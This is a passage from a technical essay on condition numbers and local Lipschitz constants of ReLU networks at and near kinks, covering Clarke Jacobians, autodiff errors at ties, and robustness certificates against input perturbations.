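Raising x1 alone moves the output 2.24 times as far as the input, while lowering x1 alone moves it the same distance as the input. An ordinary derivative would give the same factor both ways, because it is linear in d and reversing d would only negate the result. The largest factor over all directions of length 1 is √8, for (1, −1)/√2, and the condition number is again 4. Raising x1 by 1% and lowering x2 by 1% changes the input by 1% of its length and the output by 4%.

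This calculation suggests a replacement for the formula that works at kinks and everywhere else in a ReLU network, provided that the output is nonzero:

cond(f, x) = (largest length of the directional derivative over all directions of length 1) · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

### The largest norm over a region

Clarke's set has a more direct use in computing local Lipschitz constants. For a smooth function with one output, mathematicians already knew that the local Lipschitz constant over a suitable region equals the largest gradient norm there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, extended this to functions with kinks and several outputs. For a Lipschitz function f on an open set X, and for any choice of norms on the input and the output, their theorem is

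local Lipschitz constant of f over X = supremum of ‖G‖ over all G in the generalized Jacobians at points of X

Their proof first shows that kinks cannot raise the supremum of the Jacobian norm, so it is enough to consider differentiable inputs. A norm is convex, so over a convex hull it is largest at one of the matrices that generate the hull. Those matrices are limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable inputs, so the norms at those inputs come arbitrarily close to the largest one.

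The total change in the output along a straight line between two points of X is the integral of the directional derivative, so it cannot exceed the distance between the points times the largest Jacobian norm. However, the entire line may lie on a kink, as the line from (2, 2) to (3, 3) does in the example network, and then no Jacobian exists anywhere along it. Jordan and Dimakis deal with this by showing that a tiny step from a kink has nearly the same effect as the same step from a differentiable point close by. The opposite inequality is easier to prove, by starting at a differentiable point where the norm is close to the supremum and taking a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most.

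The theorem as stated requires only that X is open, but X should also be convex, because the straight line between any two inputs has to stay inside X. Without convexity the equality can fail. For example, the function ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 0 for negative t, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there. If X is all t below 0 or above 1, the derivative is zero everywhere in X, but the outputs at −0.01 and 1.01 differ by 1 over a distance of 1.02. This problem doesn't arise in the usual applications, where X is a ball or a box, because both are convex.

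For a ReLU network, the theorem implies that the local Lipschitz constant on X is the largest Jacobian norm among the linear regions that overlap X. In a small disc around (2, 2), the constant is √8. Bhowmick and colleagues conclude that an algorithm for computing the constant does not need to treat kinks separately. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the input region along the surfaces where a ReLU's argument is zero, and it excludes those surfaces by defining the parts with strict inequalities. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed in a part, the Jacobian exists at every point in it. Computing the exact constant still takes a lot of computation, and Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, expect it to be possible only for very small networks.

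### One moving point or two

At (2, 2), Clarke's set and the limit definition both gave a condition number of 4. They do not always agree, because they correspond to different limits. The limit definition compares f(x + d) with f(x), so one of the two points is always x. Clarke's set corresponds to the limit of the local Lipschitz constant, which compares f at any two points in a region.

*Lipschitz behavior of the robust regularization* (Lewis and Pang, 2008) defines both limits. The calmness modulus at x is the upper limit of ‖f(y) − f(x)‖/‖y − x‖ as y approaches x. The Lipschitz modulus at x is the upper limit of ‖f(y) − f(z)‖/‖y − z‖ as y and z both approach x. The Lipschitz modulus is at least as large as the calmness modulus, because z can be x. The relative condition number is the calmness modulus times ‖x‖/‖f(x)‖, while the largest norm in Clarke's set is the Lipschitz modulus.

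Inside a linear region both moduli equal ‖J‖, but at a kink they can differ. An example is the function max(0, min(x, y)), which a small ReLU network can compute as ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y)). Near the origin, the function equals x where 0 < x < y, y where 0 < y < x, and 0 where either input is negative. The gradients in these three regions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so Clarke's set at the origin is the triangle with those corners, and the largest norm of any vector in it is 1.

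Starting from the origin, however, no perturbation changes the output by as much as its own length. Raising x alone has no effect, because y is still zero and so is the minimum. The output changes most when both inputs rise equally. A step of length 1 then raises each input by 1/√2, and the output rises by the same amount, so the calmness modulus is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. A ratio of 1 requires two points that are both away from the origin. For instance, moving from (0.01, 0.02) to (0.011, 0.02) changes both the input and the output by 0.001.

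This example generalizes to any ReLU network. Where several linear regions meet at a point, each region has its own Jacobian. The Lipschitz modulus at that point is the largest norm among these Jacobians. The calmness modulus is the largest factor by which any of them stretches a direction that leads from the point into its own region. The two moduli differ when the Jacobian with the largest norm stretches by that much only in directions that lead outside its region. In the example, the gradient (1, 0) belongs to the region where 0 < x < y, but a step from the origin along (1, 0) does not enter that region.

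Clarke's theory contains the same distinction for directional derivatives. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) starts from Clarke's generalized directional derivative, which is the largest rate of increase in a direction d from starting points at or approaching x. For max(0, min(x, y)) at the origin in the direction (1, 0), the ordinary directional derivative is 0 and Clarke's is 1. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts* calls a function "Clarke regular" when the two derivatives agree in every direction.

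Lewis and Pang prove that the calmness and Lipschitz moduli are equal at any point where a function with one output is Lipschitz and subdifferentially regular. Smooth functions, convex functions, and sums and maxima of these are all regular. ReLU and max pooling are convex on their own, but negative weights in later layers can destroy convexity, as the minus sign does in ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y)). The moduli can also be equal without regularity. For example, −ReLU(t) is not regular at zero, but both of its moduli there are 1.

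A network with several outputs can have a gap even if each output is convex. Take (ReLU(2x + y), ReLU(−2x + y)), which has a single layer of ReLUs. Where both are active, the Jacobian has norm √8, which it reaches along the x-axis. But a step from the origin along the x-axis activates only one ReLU, and the largest stretch from the origin is √5. Stretching one input of the earlier example makes the gap as large as one likes:

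| Function | Point | Calmness modulus | Lipschitz modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| example network | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| max(0, min(x, y)) | (0, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |
| (ReLU(2x + y), ReLU(−2x + y)) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| max(0, min(x, y/100)) | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |

The difference is easy to overlook. In *Bridging local and semilocal stability*, Camacho (2026) proves a corollary about the solutions of quadratic programs, a class of optimisation problems. In one step of the proof, Camacho asserts that the two moduli "identically coincide" for piecewise affine mappings, on the grounds that both equal the largest norm among the same matrices. All four functions in the table are continuous and piecewise affine, and three of them are counterexamples. The corollary may still be true, because the solutions of quadratic programs have additional structure, but that step needs a different argument.

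The calmness and Lipschitz moduli can also differ where a function is differentiable. Lewis and Pang give the example x²·sin(1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0. This function is differentiable everywhere, and its calmness modulus at zero is 0. Its Lipschitz modulus there is infinite, because the function oscillates ever faster near zero, which makes its slope unbounded. ReLU networks cannot behave like this, because their Jacobians take only finitely many values.

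### Condition numbers written with Clarke's gradient

Savostianova and colleagues define the condition number by the limit with x fixed, and then give a formula for activation functions:

cond(σ, x) = supremum of |ν|·|x| / |σ(x)| over all ν in Clarke's generalized gradient of σ at x

This is correct for a function of one variable that is smooth on each side of its kinks, because x can only increase or decrease, and either change enters the region whose slope applies. Hardtanh, for example, equals t between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that interval. At x = 1 its generalized gradient is the interval from 0 to 1, and the formula gives a condition number of 1. Lowering x by 1% does lower the output by 1%, while raising x has no effect.

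Their appendix writes the same formula with norms in place of absolute values. With Euclidean norms, the formula is still correct for a layer that applies an activation function to each entry separately, because perturbing a single entry reaches the largest slope. For a general function of several variables, it gives only an upper bound. An example is max(1, min(x1, x2)) at (1, 1), which is the earlier example shifted so that neither the input nor the output is zero. The calmness modulus is 1/√2 and the input has length √2, so the condition number is 1, but the formula with Clarke's gradient gives √2 ≈ 1.41. If the second input is again compressed by a factor of 100 around its kink, the formula still gives 1.41, but the true condition number is 0.014.

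A bound on sensitivity that uses Clarke's set at a kink may be too pessimistic, but it covers every perturbation that the limit definition would count. The overestimate also disappears in the supremum of the condition number over all inputs, which Savostianova and colleagues try to control during training. Lewis and Pang prove that on a convex neighbourhood the Lipschitz modulus at x is the upper limit of the calmness moduli at points near x. They divide the segment between two points into short steps and bound the change over each step by the calmness modulus at a point on it. So if Clarke's formula gives 1.41 at a kink, the limit definition gives values arbitrarily close to 1.41 at inputs right beside it. The two definitions therefore give the same supremum over an open set of inputs with nonzero outputs.

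At a single input, the better choice depends on how precisely that input is known. If x is exact and only a later perturbation matters, the calmness modulus is the right quantity. But suppose that (1, 1) is a measurement and the true input is (1.001, 1.002). Near the true input, max(1, min(x1, x2)) equals x1, and the condition number is 1.41. For inexact inputs, the larger number describes the sensitivity better, even though no perturbation from exactly (1, 1) attains it.

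### Inputs on kinks and near them

Rademacher's theorem implies that the kinks have measure zero, so an input drawn from a distribution with a probability density has zero probability of landing on one. But digital inputs have no density, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers. The set of all possible digital images therefore also has measure zero, and the theorem alone does not rule out that every one of them lies on a kink.

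In the example network, suppose that x1 and x2 are independent pixel values, each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 255. Then about 0.4% of inputs lie exactly on a kink, because x1 = x2 for 256 of the 65,536 possible inputs and x1 + x2 = 2 for two others. In real images the share could be much higher, because neighbouring pixels often have the same value.

Max pooling makes it likely that an input lies exactly on a kink. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so neighbouring patches in a blank background produce exactly the same value. Max pooling over these values gives a tie, which changing a single pixel can break. If the tied values are all zero because a ReLU received negative inputs, a small enough perturbation leaves them at zero, and the tie causes no kink in the output. When the tied values are positive, the output does have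 a kink unless later layers cancel it.

An attacker who searches for the perturbation that minimizes the margin may also reach a kink without looking for one. Inside a linear region, the margin is an affine function of the input, so it has no minimum in the region's interior unless it is constant there. The search therefore tends to end either at the limit of the allowed perturbation or at a kink. At a minimum on a kink, the Jacobians on all sides can be far from zero. For example, |t| has its minimum at t = 0, where the slopes on the two sides are −1 and 1. The zero slope that normally marks a minimum appears only among the averages of these slopes in Clarke's set.

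*Deep networks with ReLU activation functions can be smooth statistical models* (Rynkiewicz, 2022) describes a problem that discrete data cause for derivatives with respect to the weights. If the input x is either −1 or 1 and a unit computes ReLU(βx + γ), then setting β = γ puts the input −1 exactly on the kink, and that input may make up half the data. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs gives them a density, which removes the problem.

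The paper also claims that adversarial attacks are mainly due to the discreteness of pixels, but this claim is much less convincing. Its evidence is one photograph of a hog, which a network classifies correctly with probability 0.996. A small perturbation reduces this to less than 0.00001 and raises the probability of a wombat close to 1. Adding Gaussian noise returns the probability of a hog to more than 0.99. But the perturbation was designed for the network without noise, and the demonstration does not test one designed to allow for the noise. Differentiability also does not limit how steep a function is. A linear function of 784 inputs with weights of 1 and −1 is differentiable everywhere, and changing each input by only 0.03 can change its output by 23.5.

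Inputs near a kink are a more common problem than inputs on one, and neither Rademacher's theorem nor Clarke's set helps with them. At (2, 2.01) the example network is differentiable, its Jacobian is [[0, 0], [1, 1]], and its condition number is about 2. At (2, 1.99), on the other side of the line x1 = x2, the condition number is about 4. Because (2, 2.01) is inside a linear region, the generalized Jacobian there contains only the ordinary Jacobian and doesn't reflect the steeper region 0.007 away. If x1 rises by 0.1 and x2 falls by 0.1, the linear estimate from that Jacobian leaves the output at (0, 2.01), but the actual output is (0.38, 2.01).

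## Does automatic differentiation return the right Jacobian at a kink?

Libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX compute a network's Jacobian by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the program that defines the network. If no ReLU has an argument of zero and no max pooling has a tie, they return the true Jacobian up to rounding error. At other inputs they still return a matrix and give no warning, but the matrix can be wrong even where the network has no kink.

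### The value at zero

Backpropagation is the form of automatic differentiation used to train networks. It runs the network forwards, stores the intermediate values, and then multiplies the layers' derivatives together, starting from the output. For a ReLU network, the result is the product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices that Bhowmick and colleagues write out.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so an automatic differentiation library has to choose a value to return there. Any value from 0 to 1 is defensible, because the Clarke subdifferential of ReLU at zero is the interval [0, 1]. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021).

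In the example network at (2, 2), this convention treats the first ReLU as inactive. Backpropagation therefore returns [[0, 0], [1, 1]], whose norm is √2, so the computed relative condition number is √2·√8/2 = 2 instead of the true value, 4. Setting ReLU'(0) = 1 would give the right answer here but not everywhere. For example, the function ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) has slope 1 just to the left of t = 0 and slope 0 just to the right. At t = 0, the standard convention gives the steeper slope, 1, while the alternative gives 0.

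The matrix [[0, 0], [1, 1]] is the correct Jacobian on one side of the kink, but backpropagation can also return a matrix that is not the Jacobian at any nearby point.

### A wrong slope for the identity

Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the function equals x and its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, PyTorch sets both ReLU derivatives to zero and returns a slope of 2.

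The error arises because the two choices treat ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as both inactive, which is true of no input near zero except zero itself. ReLU(x) is inactive only when x is negative or zero, and ReLU(−x) only when x is positive or zero. In Clarke's theory, the sum rule fails. Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* explains that Clarke's set for a sum lies inside the sum of the separate sets but may be smaller. Backpropagation picks one element for each term and adds them, so the total can fall outside Clarke's set for the whole function.

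The computed slope can also be too small, which is worse for a measure of sensitivity. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x, automatic differentiation returns a slope of 0 at zero instead of 1. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, add the example ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), which has a kink at zero. Its slope is ½ on the left and 1 on the right, but automatic differentiation again returns 0.

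The error can be arbitrarily large. For any number c, the expression x + c(x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) equals x, but automatic differentiation computes its slope at zero as 1 + c. The error can also occur at many inputs. Lee and colleagues add up many such terms, one for each number that a computer can represent. The resulting program computes x plus a constant, but automatic differentiation returns the same wrong slope, which they can choose freely, at every input the computer can store. This program is contrived, but it shows how much the result depends on how the programmer wrote the function. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) makes the same point about nonsmooth programs in general.

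### General position

Jordan and Dimakis found a condition, called general position, that rules out these contradictions. A ReLU network with d inputs is in general position if, for every choice of k ReLUs, the inputs at which all k ReLUs have an argument of zero form finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − k. If k is greater than d, there must be no such inputs.

The example network meets this condition because each of its two ReLUs has an argument of zero along a line, and the lines cross at a single point, which has dimension 2 − 2 = 0. The identity written with two ReLUs does not meet it. With only one input, the condition requires that the two arguments never be zero together, but both are zero at x = 0.

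Suppose the chain rule may use any value from 0 to 1 as the derivative of each ReLU whose argument is zero. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for a network in general position, the set of all matrices the chain rule can then produce is exactly the generalized Jacobian at every input. They also prove that the set of weights for which a network is not in general position has measure zero.

"Exactly" is slightly too strong when the ReLUs at zero lie in different layers. Consider the network

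ReLU(ReLU(x1) + 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x2 + 1) − 2·ReLU(x1) − 1)

This network is in general position, and four linear regions meet at (0, 0), with gradients (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). If s is the value chosen for the derivative of ReLU(x1) and t is the value chosen for the derivative of the last outer ReLU, the chain rule gives (s(1 − 2t), t). Clarke's set contains (0.5, 0.5), the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the chain rule cannot produce it because t = 0.5 makes the first entry zero. The theorem becomes correct if we include all weighted averages of the chain rule's results. Including them doesn't change the largest norm, so Jordan and Dimakis's method for computing Lipschitz constants is unaffected.

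The statement about almost all weights assumes that each weight is a real number that can vary independently of the others. A convolutional layer repeats the same weights many times, and designers sometimes set weights to zero or round them coarsely. Networks with these constraints form a set of measure zero among all possible networks, so the theorem does not show that they are usually in general position.

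### One matrix out of many

General position guarantees that the whole collection of matrices is right, but a library returns only one of them. Under the standard convention, that matrix is the Jacobian of the region where every ReLU at zero is inactive. If k ReLUs are at zero, 2^k regions meet at the input, and another region may well be steeper. This is why the condition number at (2, 2) was computed as 2 instead of 4, even though the example network is in general position.

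*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) describes a JAX tool that also computes gradients for the branches not taken. The tool runs a function once and records every maximum or absolute value where another branch is tied or nearly tied with the one taken. It then reruns the function for each combination of branches and differentiates each run. For the first output of the example network at (2, 2), this gives both gradients, (0, 0) and (2, −2). With a tolerance of 0.02, it also gives both gradients at the nearby input (2, 2.01).

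Hückelheim and colleagues prove that if the tolerance is zero and the tool records every possible branch, the results include all the limits of nearby gradients. The largest norm among them is therefore at least as large as the largest in Clarke's set, and may be larger. For example, the function t + max(t, 0) − max(t, 0) equals t, but the tool treats the two maxima as independent and returns slopes of 0, 1 and 2. The number of runs is a more serious limitation, because each additional tie can double it, and 30 ties can require about a billion runs. Hückelheim and colleagues designed the tool for optimisation and tested it on problems with at most 12 variables, so its usefulness for large networks is unknown.

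### Conservative gradients

Backpropagation does not always return an element of Clarke's set, but it does return an element of a conservative field, which Bolte and Pauwels (2019) introduced in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning*. For a function with one output, a conservative field assigns a set of vectors to each input. If the input moves along a path x(t), then at almost every time t, the output's rate of change must equal v·x′(t) for every vector v in the set at x(t).

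For the identity function f(x) = x, one can assign the slope 1 at every nonzero input and all slopes in the interval [0, 2] at zero. A path that passes through zero is there only for an instant, so the wrong slopes have no effect. While a path rests at zero, x′(t) = 0, so multiplying any slope by x′(t) gives the correct rate of change, which is zero. The field is therefore conservative, even though every slope it assigns at zero except 1 is wrong.

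Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation produces a conservative field for the functions they consider, whether it works forwards or backwards through the program. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that this is enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges with probability 1. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights using gradients from small batches of examples.

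The same guarantee is much less useful for measuring sensitivity. It ensures the correct total change along a path, but a condition number depends on the Jacobian at one input, where a conservative field can contain wrong values of any size. *MASLA* (2025), which uses such gradients to draw random samples, gives a similar warning. Keeping the program and its conventions fixed makes the computed gradient reproducible, but the gradient may still lie outside Clarke's set.

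### Experiments on rounding and ties

Bertoin and colleagues tested whether the choice of ReLU'(0) matters in practice. They trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same initial weights and the same batches. One copy used ReLU'(0) = 0 and the other ReLU'(0) = 1. In exact arithmetic, the two should almost surely stay identical. In 32-bit arithmetic, they stayed identical until iteration 65 and then diverged, because the computed input to a ReLU was exactly zero. The divergence disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic.

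They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and went through all of MNIST with each set. The two conventions rarely gave different gradients on a batch, but when they did, the differences were large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the median difference was 25 times the length of the gradient.

Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, ran a similar experiment on max pooling. When several values tie for the maximum, libraries usually assign the whole derivative to the first one. Boustany compared this rule with one that divides the derivative equally among the tied values. The choice of rule can also make a computed derivative wrong here. For example, a program could compute the maximum of (t, 2t, 3t, 4t) with the first rule and subtract the same maximum computed with the second. The result is always zero, but its computed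 derivative at t = 0 is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

Boustany tested VGG11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 random weight settings. Many differences between the two rules were tiny rounding errors, so the study counted only differences above a threshold.

| Share affected by the choice | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU'(0), weight settings (Bertoin and colleagues) | 100% | 40% | 0% |
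| ReLU'(0), batches | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| max pooling, weight settings (Boustany) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| max pooling, batches | 100% | 46.67% | 0% |

The two studies used different networks, images and criteria, so the difference between their batch rows does not measure the effect of max pooling alone. The effect of precision is much clearer, because both choices stopped mattering at 64 bits.

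Different gradients do not necessarily lead to worse training. Bertoin and colleagues originally reported that values of ReLU'(0) other than 0 reduced the accuracy of trained networks, but Boustany reports that their 2023 erratum describes a much weaker effect. In Boustany's own training runs, neither rule for max pooling had an advantage. Training became unstable only when the derivative at ties was thousands of times too large.

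### Derivatives with respect to weights and inputs

Both experiments compared derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, whereas a condition number needs derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The two calculations use the same ReLU and max-pooling derivatives, so a tie can affect either one, but good results for weights do not always hold for inputs.

Lee and colleagues prove the strongest results for derivatives with respect to the weights, with the input fixed and the weights limited to values a computer can represent. If every ReLU has its own bias, automatic differentiation gives the true derivative wherever one exists and an element of Clarke's set elsewhere. The share of weight settings without a derivative is at most the number of ReLUs divided by the number of representable values. For a million ReLUs and about 2³² values, this bound is about 0.02%.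 The theorems assume that differentiation involves no rounding, so they do not contradict the frequent differences that Bertoin and colleagues found at lower precision.

The proof depends on being able to move each ReLU off its kink by changing its own bias. Changing an input does not move each ReLU independently. If we add biases b1 and b2 to the identity example, the function becomes 2x − ReLU(x + b1) + ReLU(−x + b2). At x = b1 = b2 = 0, lowering both biases slightly switches off both ReLUs, so the software's choice is consistent for derivatives with respect to the biases. But changing x always switches on one of the ReLUs, and the computed derivative with respect to x is still 2 instead of 1.

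Park, Chun and Lee (2024), in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, extended the analysis to batches, shared biases and max pooling. They found that the derivative with respect to the weights can fall outside Clarke's set, and they gave a condition that rules this out. The condition held at every step when they trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, even though ties occurred in 3% to 4% of the maxima in the first max-pooling layer.

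Many of those ties came from identical image patches. Such a tie doesn't affect the derivative with respect to the weights, which is the same for both patches, but it does affect the derivative with respect to the input, because the patches are in different places in the image. The library assigns all the sensitivity to the pixels of the first patch and none to those of the second, although brightening a pixel in the second patch can also raise the maximum.

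The best rule for training can be a poor one for measuring sensitivity. Boustany recommends dividing the derivative equally among tied values because this gives the smallest norm. For the maximum of four equal numbers, the gradient is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), with norm ½. But raising any one of the numbers raises the maximum by the same amount, so the true sensitivity is 1. The usual rule gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which has the correct norm of 1.

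The frequencies reported in these four studies are a reason to check for ties, especially in networks with max pooling. But none of the studies measured how often ties make a computed input sensitivity wrong, so the frequencies are not error rates for condition numbers.

### Checking a computed sensitivity

The most direct check is to look for ReLU arguments that are exactly zero and for ties in max pooling. If there are none, the computed Jacobian is correct up to rounding. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic removes many ties that rounding creates, but not those in the data. For example, x1 − x2 is zero at (2, 2) at any precision.

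If there are ties, one can add a tiny random perturbation to the input and recompute the Jacobian. *A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (2026) uses the same method to get valid gradients with respect to a model's parameters. For the identity example, any nonzero perturbation gives the correct slope of 1. For the example network at (2, 2), about half of all small perturbations give a condition number near 4 and the rest give one near 2, so it is best to try several and keep the largest condition number. The probability that ten random perturbations all miss the steeper side is about 0.1%. If many regions meet at the input, however, a narrow one is easy to miss.

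Another check is to move the input a small distance h in some direction, measure how far the output moves, and divide by h. This finite difference does not depend on any convention for derivatives. At (2, 2), a step that raises x1 and lowers x2 equally gives a ratio of 2.83, while the opposite step gives 0. The computed Jacobian predicts 0 for both, so the first step reveals the error. The common central difference, which subtracts the outputs on either side and divides by 2h, would give 1.41 and hide the difference between the two directions.

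Testing only the direction that the computed Jacobian stretches most can also miss an error. At (2, 2) this means raising both inputs equally, which gives a ratio of 1.41, as the Jacobian predicts. The check passes even though the condition number is wrong by a factor of two. Raising x1 alone gives 2.24 where the Jacobian predicts 1, so testing each input separately, in both directions, would have found the error.

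## How large a perturbation does a local measure cover?

A correct Jacobian describes a ReLU network exactly only within one linear region, and real perturbations may be large enough to leave that region. Rounding a pixel to 8 bits changes it by up to 1/510 of its range, and an attacker in a robustness benchmark may change it by 8/255. Since the network is differentiable at almost every input, the distance to the nearest kinks matters much more at these sizes than whether the network is differentiable at the input itself.

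### From a slope to a distance

For a classifier, the slope of the margin gives an estimate of how far the input must move before a rival class catches up. Let m(x) be the margin at x, and let g be its gradient, the vector of its partial derivatives. To first order, a perturbation d changes the margin by g·d. Among perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one that points directly against g lowers the margin most, by ‖g‖ per unit of length. The margin should therefore reach zero at a distance of

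gradient estimate = m(x) / ‖g‖

If the attacker's limit applies to each entry separately (the ℓ∞ norm), the worst perturbation changes every entry by the full amount, and the ℓ1 norm of g replaces the Euclidean norm. With more than two classes, the estimate is the smallest of those calculated for each rival class.

This estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the decision boundary. A local Lipschitz constant removes the assumption. If L is the margin's constant over a ball of radius R around x, the margin at distance r from x is at least m(x) − L·r, which is positive while r is below m(x)/L. The argument only covers points inside the ball, so the guaranteed distance is

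certificate = the smaller of m(x)/L and R

Weng and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks, extending a result by Hein and Andriushchenko for differentiable classifiers. L is at least the gradient norm at x, so the certificate never exceeds the gradient estimate. The certificate also never exceeds the true distance, whereas the gradient estimate can be too large or too small.

The constant L describes the margin. A bound on the whole output also gives a certificate, but usually a smaller one. If the output moves by a distance s, the difference between two logits can change by up to √2·s, so the certificate is the margin divided by √2 times the output's constant. For the example network at (2, 1), this is 1/(√2·√8) = 0.25. The margin's own constant gives a larger certificate, 0.316, because the perturbation that moves the output furthest is not the one that lowers the margin fastest.

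### Three inputs of the example network

In the right-hand region, where both ReLUs are active, the margin of class 1 over class 2 is x1 − 3x2 + 2. Its gradient is (1, −3), with norm √10 ≈ 3.16. In the region below (1, 1), where only the first ReLU is active, the margin is 2x1 − 2x2 and its gradient norm is √8 ≈ 2.83.

At (2, 1), both kinks are 0.707 away. The gradient estimate is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316, which equals the distance to the nearest tie found earlier. A ball of that radius contains no kink, so the certificate is also 1/√10.

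At (1.4, 0.5), the margin is 1.8 and the gradient estimate is 1.8/√8 ≈ 0.636. However, the line x1 + x2 = 2 is only 0.071 away, and beyond it the second ReLU switches on and the margin falls more steeply. The two logits tie at (1.21, 1.07), 0.601 from the input, so the gradient estimate is too large. An attacker limited to a perturbation of length 0.62 would succeed, although the estimate implies that no perturbation that short could change the prediction. The certificate uses the steeper slope for the entire distance, which gives 1.8/√10 ≈ 0.569, about 5% below the true distance.

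The estimate errs in the other direction at (0.9, 0.6). The margin there is 0.6, so the gradient estimate is 0.6/√8 ≈ 0.212. Moving that far leads to (0.75, 0.75), where both outputs are zero. Going further in the same direction leaves them tied at zero, because both ReLUs are inactive. Class 2 has the larger logit only beyond (1, 1), at a distance of 0.412. If the software breaks ties in favour of class 1, the true distance is almost twice the estimate.

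| Input | Nearest kink | Certificate | Gradient estimate | Class 2 wins beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.707 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| (1.4, 0.5) | 0.071 | 0.569 | 0.636 | 0.601 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.412 |

The network is differentiable at all three inputs, so checking for differentiability would not have revealed which estimate to trust.

The certificates in the table also depend on the choice of R. At (1.4, 0.5), a ball of radius 0.5 would limit the certificate to 0.5. At (0.9, 0.6), a ball of radius 0.3 gives the value in the table, but one of radius 0.5 extends into the steeper right-hand region and lowers the certificate to 0.190. Each radius gives a valid certificate, so it is worth trying several and keeping the largest certificate.

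### How far away are the kinks?

In a ReLU network, the distance from an input x to the edge of its linear region is fairly easy to calculate. Within the region, the argument zi of each ReLU is an affine function of the input. If the gradient of zi is not zero, the ReLU's kink lies at a distance of |zi(x)| / ‖∇zi(x)‖, and the smallest of these distances is the distance to the edge. For a ReLU in a deep layer, the formula assumes that the input crosses no other kink first, which is always true for the smallest distance. The gradient estimate is exact for any perturbation smaller than that distance. The calculation takes one backward pass per ReLU, which is slow but possible for a large network.

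The size of a whole region is harder to determine. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, notes that calculating its volume is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Even approximate methods take a number of steps that grows roughly as the third or fourth power of the input dimension. Knowing the volume would still not show how large a perturbation the local measure covers, because a long, thin region can have a large volume even though every input in it is close to a kink. Daroczy also describes a way to estimate the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region. This measures how narrow the region is, but an actual input may lie far from the centre of that ball.

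A simple model suggests how much closer the nearest kink gets as a network grows. If the distances to n kinks were independent and evenly spread between 0 and D, the smallest distance would average D/(n + 1). This is about D/60 with 60 ReLUs and about a millionth of D with a million. Real distances are neither independent nor evenly spread, but in a large network some kinks are still likely to be very close.

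Jordan and Dimakis provide indirect evidence from a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. They examined ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1 around its inputs. The largest gradient norm found by random sampling was on average 42% below the true maximum in the ball. If each ball had been inside a single linear region, one sample would have given the exact maximum, so the balls must often contain regions considerably steeper than any the samples reached. Weng and colleagues report that a standard gradient attack on four other MNIST networks needed an average change of 0.18 to 0.29 per pixel, and perturbations of that size can easily cross kinks where the gradient changes substantially.

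Crossing a kink may hardly change the slope, however, because a single ReLU in a wide network may contribute very little to the gradient. The Jacobian can safely be treated as exact up to the nearest kink, but a perturbation can be many times larger than that distance without making the gradient estimate badly wrong. Working out how wrong the estimate could be requires knowing the steepest slope anywhere in the ball.

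### Why the steepest slope is hard to find

The local Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the ball, so we can compute it by finding the steepest linear region that overlaps the ball. But even a network with 60 ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of active and inactive units. Many of these do not occur at any input, and there is no simple way to tell which ones do.

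Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the Euclidean constant over all inputs is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough approximation is hard for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. Their result is that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) for every ReLU network, where d is the size of the network's description and c is any positive constant. The proof relates the problem to finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge, which is known to be hard to approximate.

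The worst error of any fast method therefore grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. This applies to the hardest networks, and trained networks may be much easier. Still, a method must be slow, return an upper bound that is sometimes very loose, or return an estimate without a guarantee.

### Exact values by mixed-integer programming

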